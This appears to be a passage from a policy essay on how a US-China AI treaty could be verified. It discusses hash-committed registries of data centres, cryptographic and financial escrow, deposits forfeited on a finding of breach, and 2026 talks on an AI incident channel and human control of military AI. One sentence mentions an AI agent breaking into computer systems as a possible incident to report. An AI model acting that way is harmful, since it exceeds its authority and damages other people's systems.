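With 50 members, a dishonest secretariat could show different versions of the registry to different governments. A shared ledger would prevent this. A simpler solution would be for the secretariat to publish one hash of the whole registry each day, so that each member could check that its copy produced the same hash.

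Hashes can also protect a declaration that a state isn't ready to reveal. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a "cryptographic escrow" for countries such as North Korea. Applied to AI, it could work like this:

1. China lists all its AI data centres and attaches a secret random number to each entry.
2. It calculates a hash of each entry with its number and gives the hashes to the United States.
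3. When inspectors are due to visit a site, China reveals that entry and its number.
4. The inspectors calculate the hash and confirm that the site was on the original list.

The random numbers stop the United States from identifying sites by hashing every likely address. China could delay giving the United States a list of possible military targets, but it couldn't later add a site and claim to have declared it from the start. If American intelligence found a data centre that matched none of the hashes, it would have evidence of a false declaration. None of this needs a blockchain, because China can sign the list of hashes and both governments can keep it.

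### Money that waits for an inspector

A contract could also pay out when an inspectorate signs a finding. Governments have used escrow this way without a blockchain. In January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. Once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran, the Bank of England released the money, much of it to repay Iran's loans.

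The same settlement created a $1 billion account to pay American claims against Iran, which Iran had to refill whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran stopped refilling it in 1992, and a tribunal did not rule on the breach until 2000. Money already in escrow was more reliable than Iran's promise to add more, which is also a reason to be wary of a deposit that needs topping up.

Escrow is better suited to a promise of payment than to a promise of restraint. Under the 1994 deal with North Korea, American fuel oil often arrived late, partly because Congress was slow to fund it. An account funded in advance could have removed that cause of delay. In an AI treaty, rich countries might pay others to register their chips and admit inspectors. A smart contract could release each month's payment when the inspectorate signed off, but a bank could do the same. The smart contract would have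 an advantage only if the parties could find no bank they all trusted.

In a more useful combination, the treaty would set the limit and provide the inspectors, and each government would require its own developers to post a deposit. This doesn't need a blockchain either, since US law already makes coal-mining companies post bonds that pay for restoring the land if the companies fail to do it. But China might suspect that Washington would excuse A, the leading US developer, after a breach. If a program took A's deposit when the international inspectorate signed a finding of breach, American officials would find it harder to overlook that finding. China would still need assurance that Washington could not order the token issuer to return the money.

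### What the United States and China have agreed

At their September 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described the same two outcomes.

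The incident channel would need some of the same groundwork as a treaty. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each side would learn what the other had noticed and chosen to share, but neither could check whether the other had left something out.

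Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could eventually help inspectors, who would need to agree on what a dangerous result looks like. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

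After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The understanding would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved one made by a machine.

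These accounts of the talks mention no chip registry, inspections or other means for either country to check the other's AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Such controls can help inspectors by keeping chips in fewer countries. But Bessent said China was trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as American sales records.
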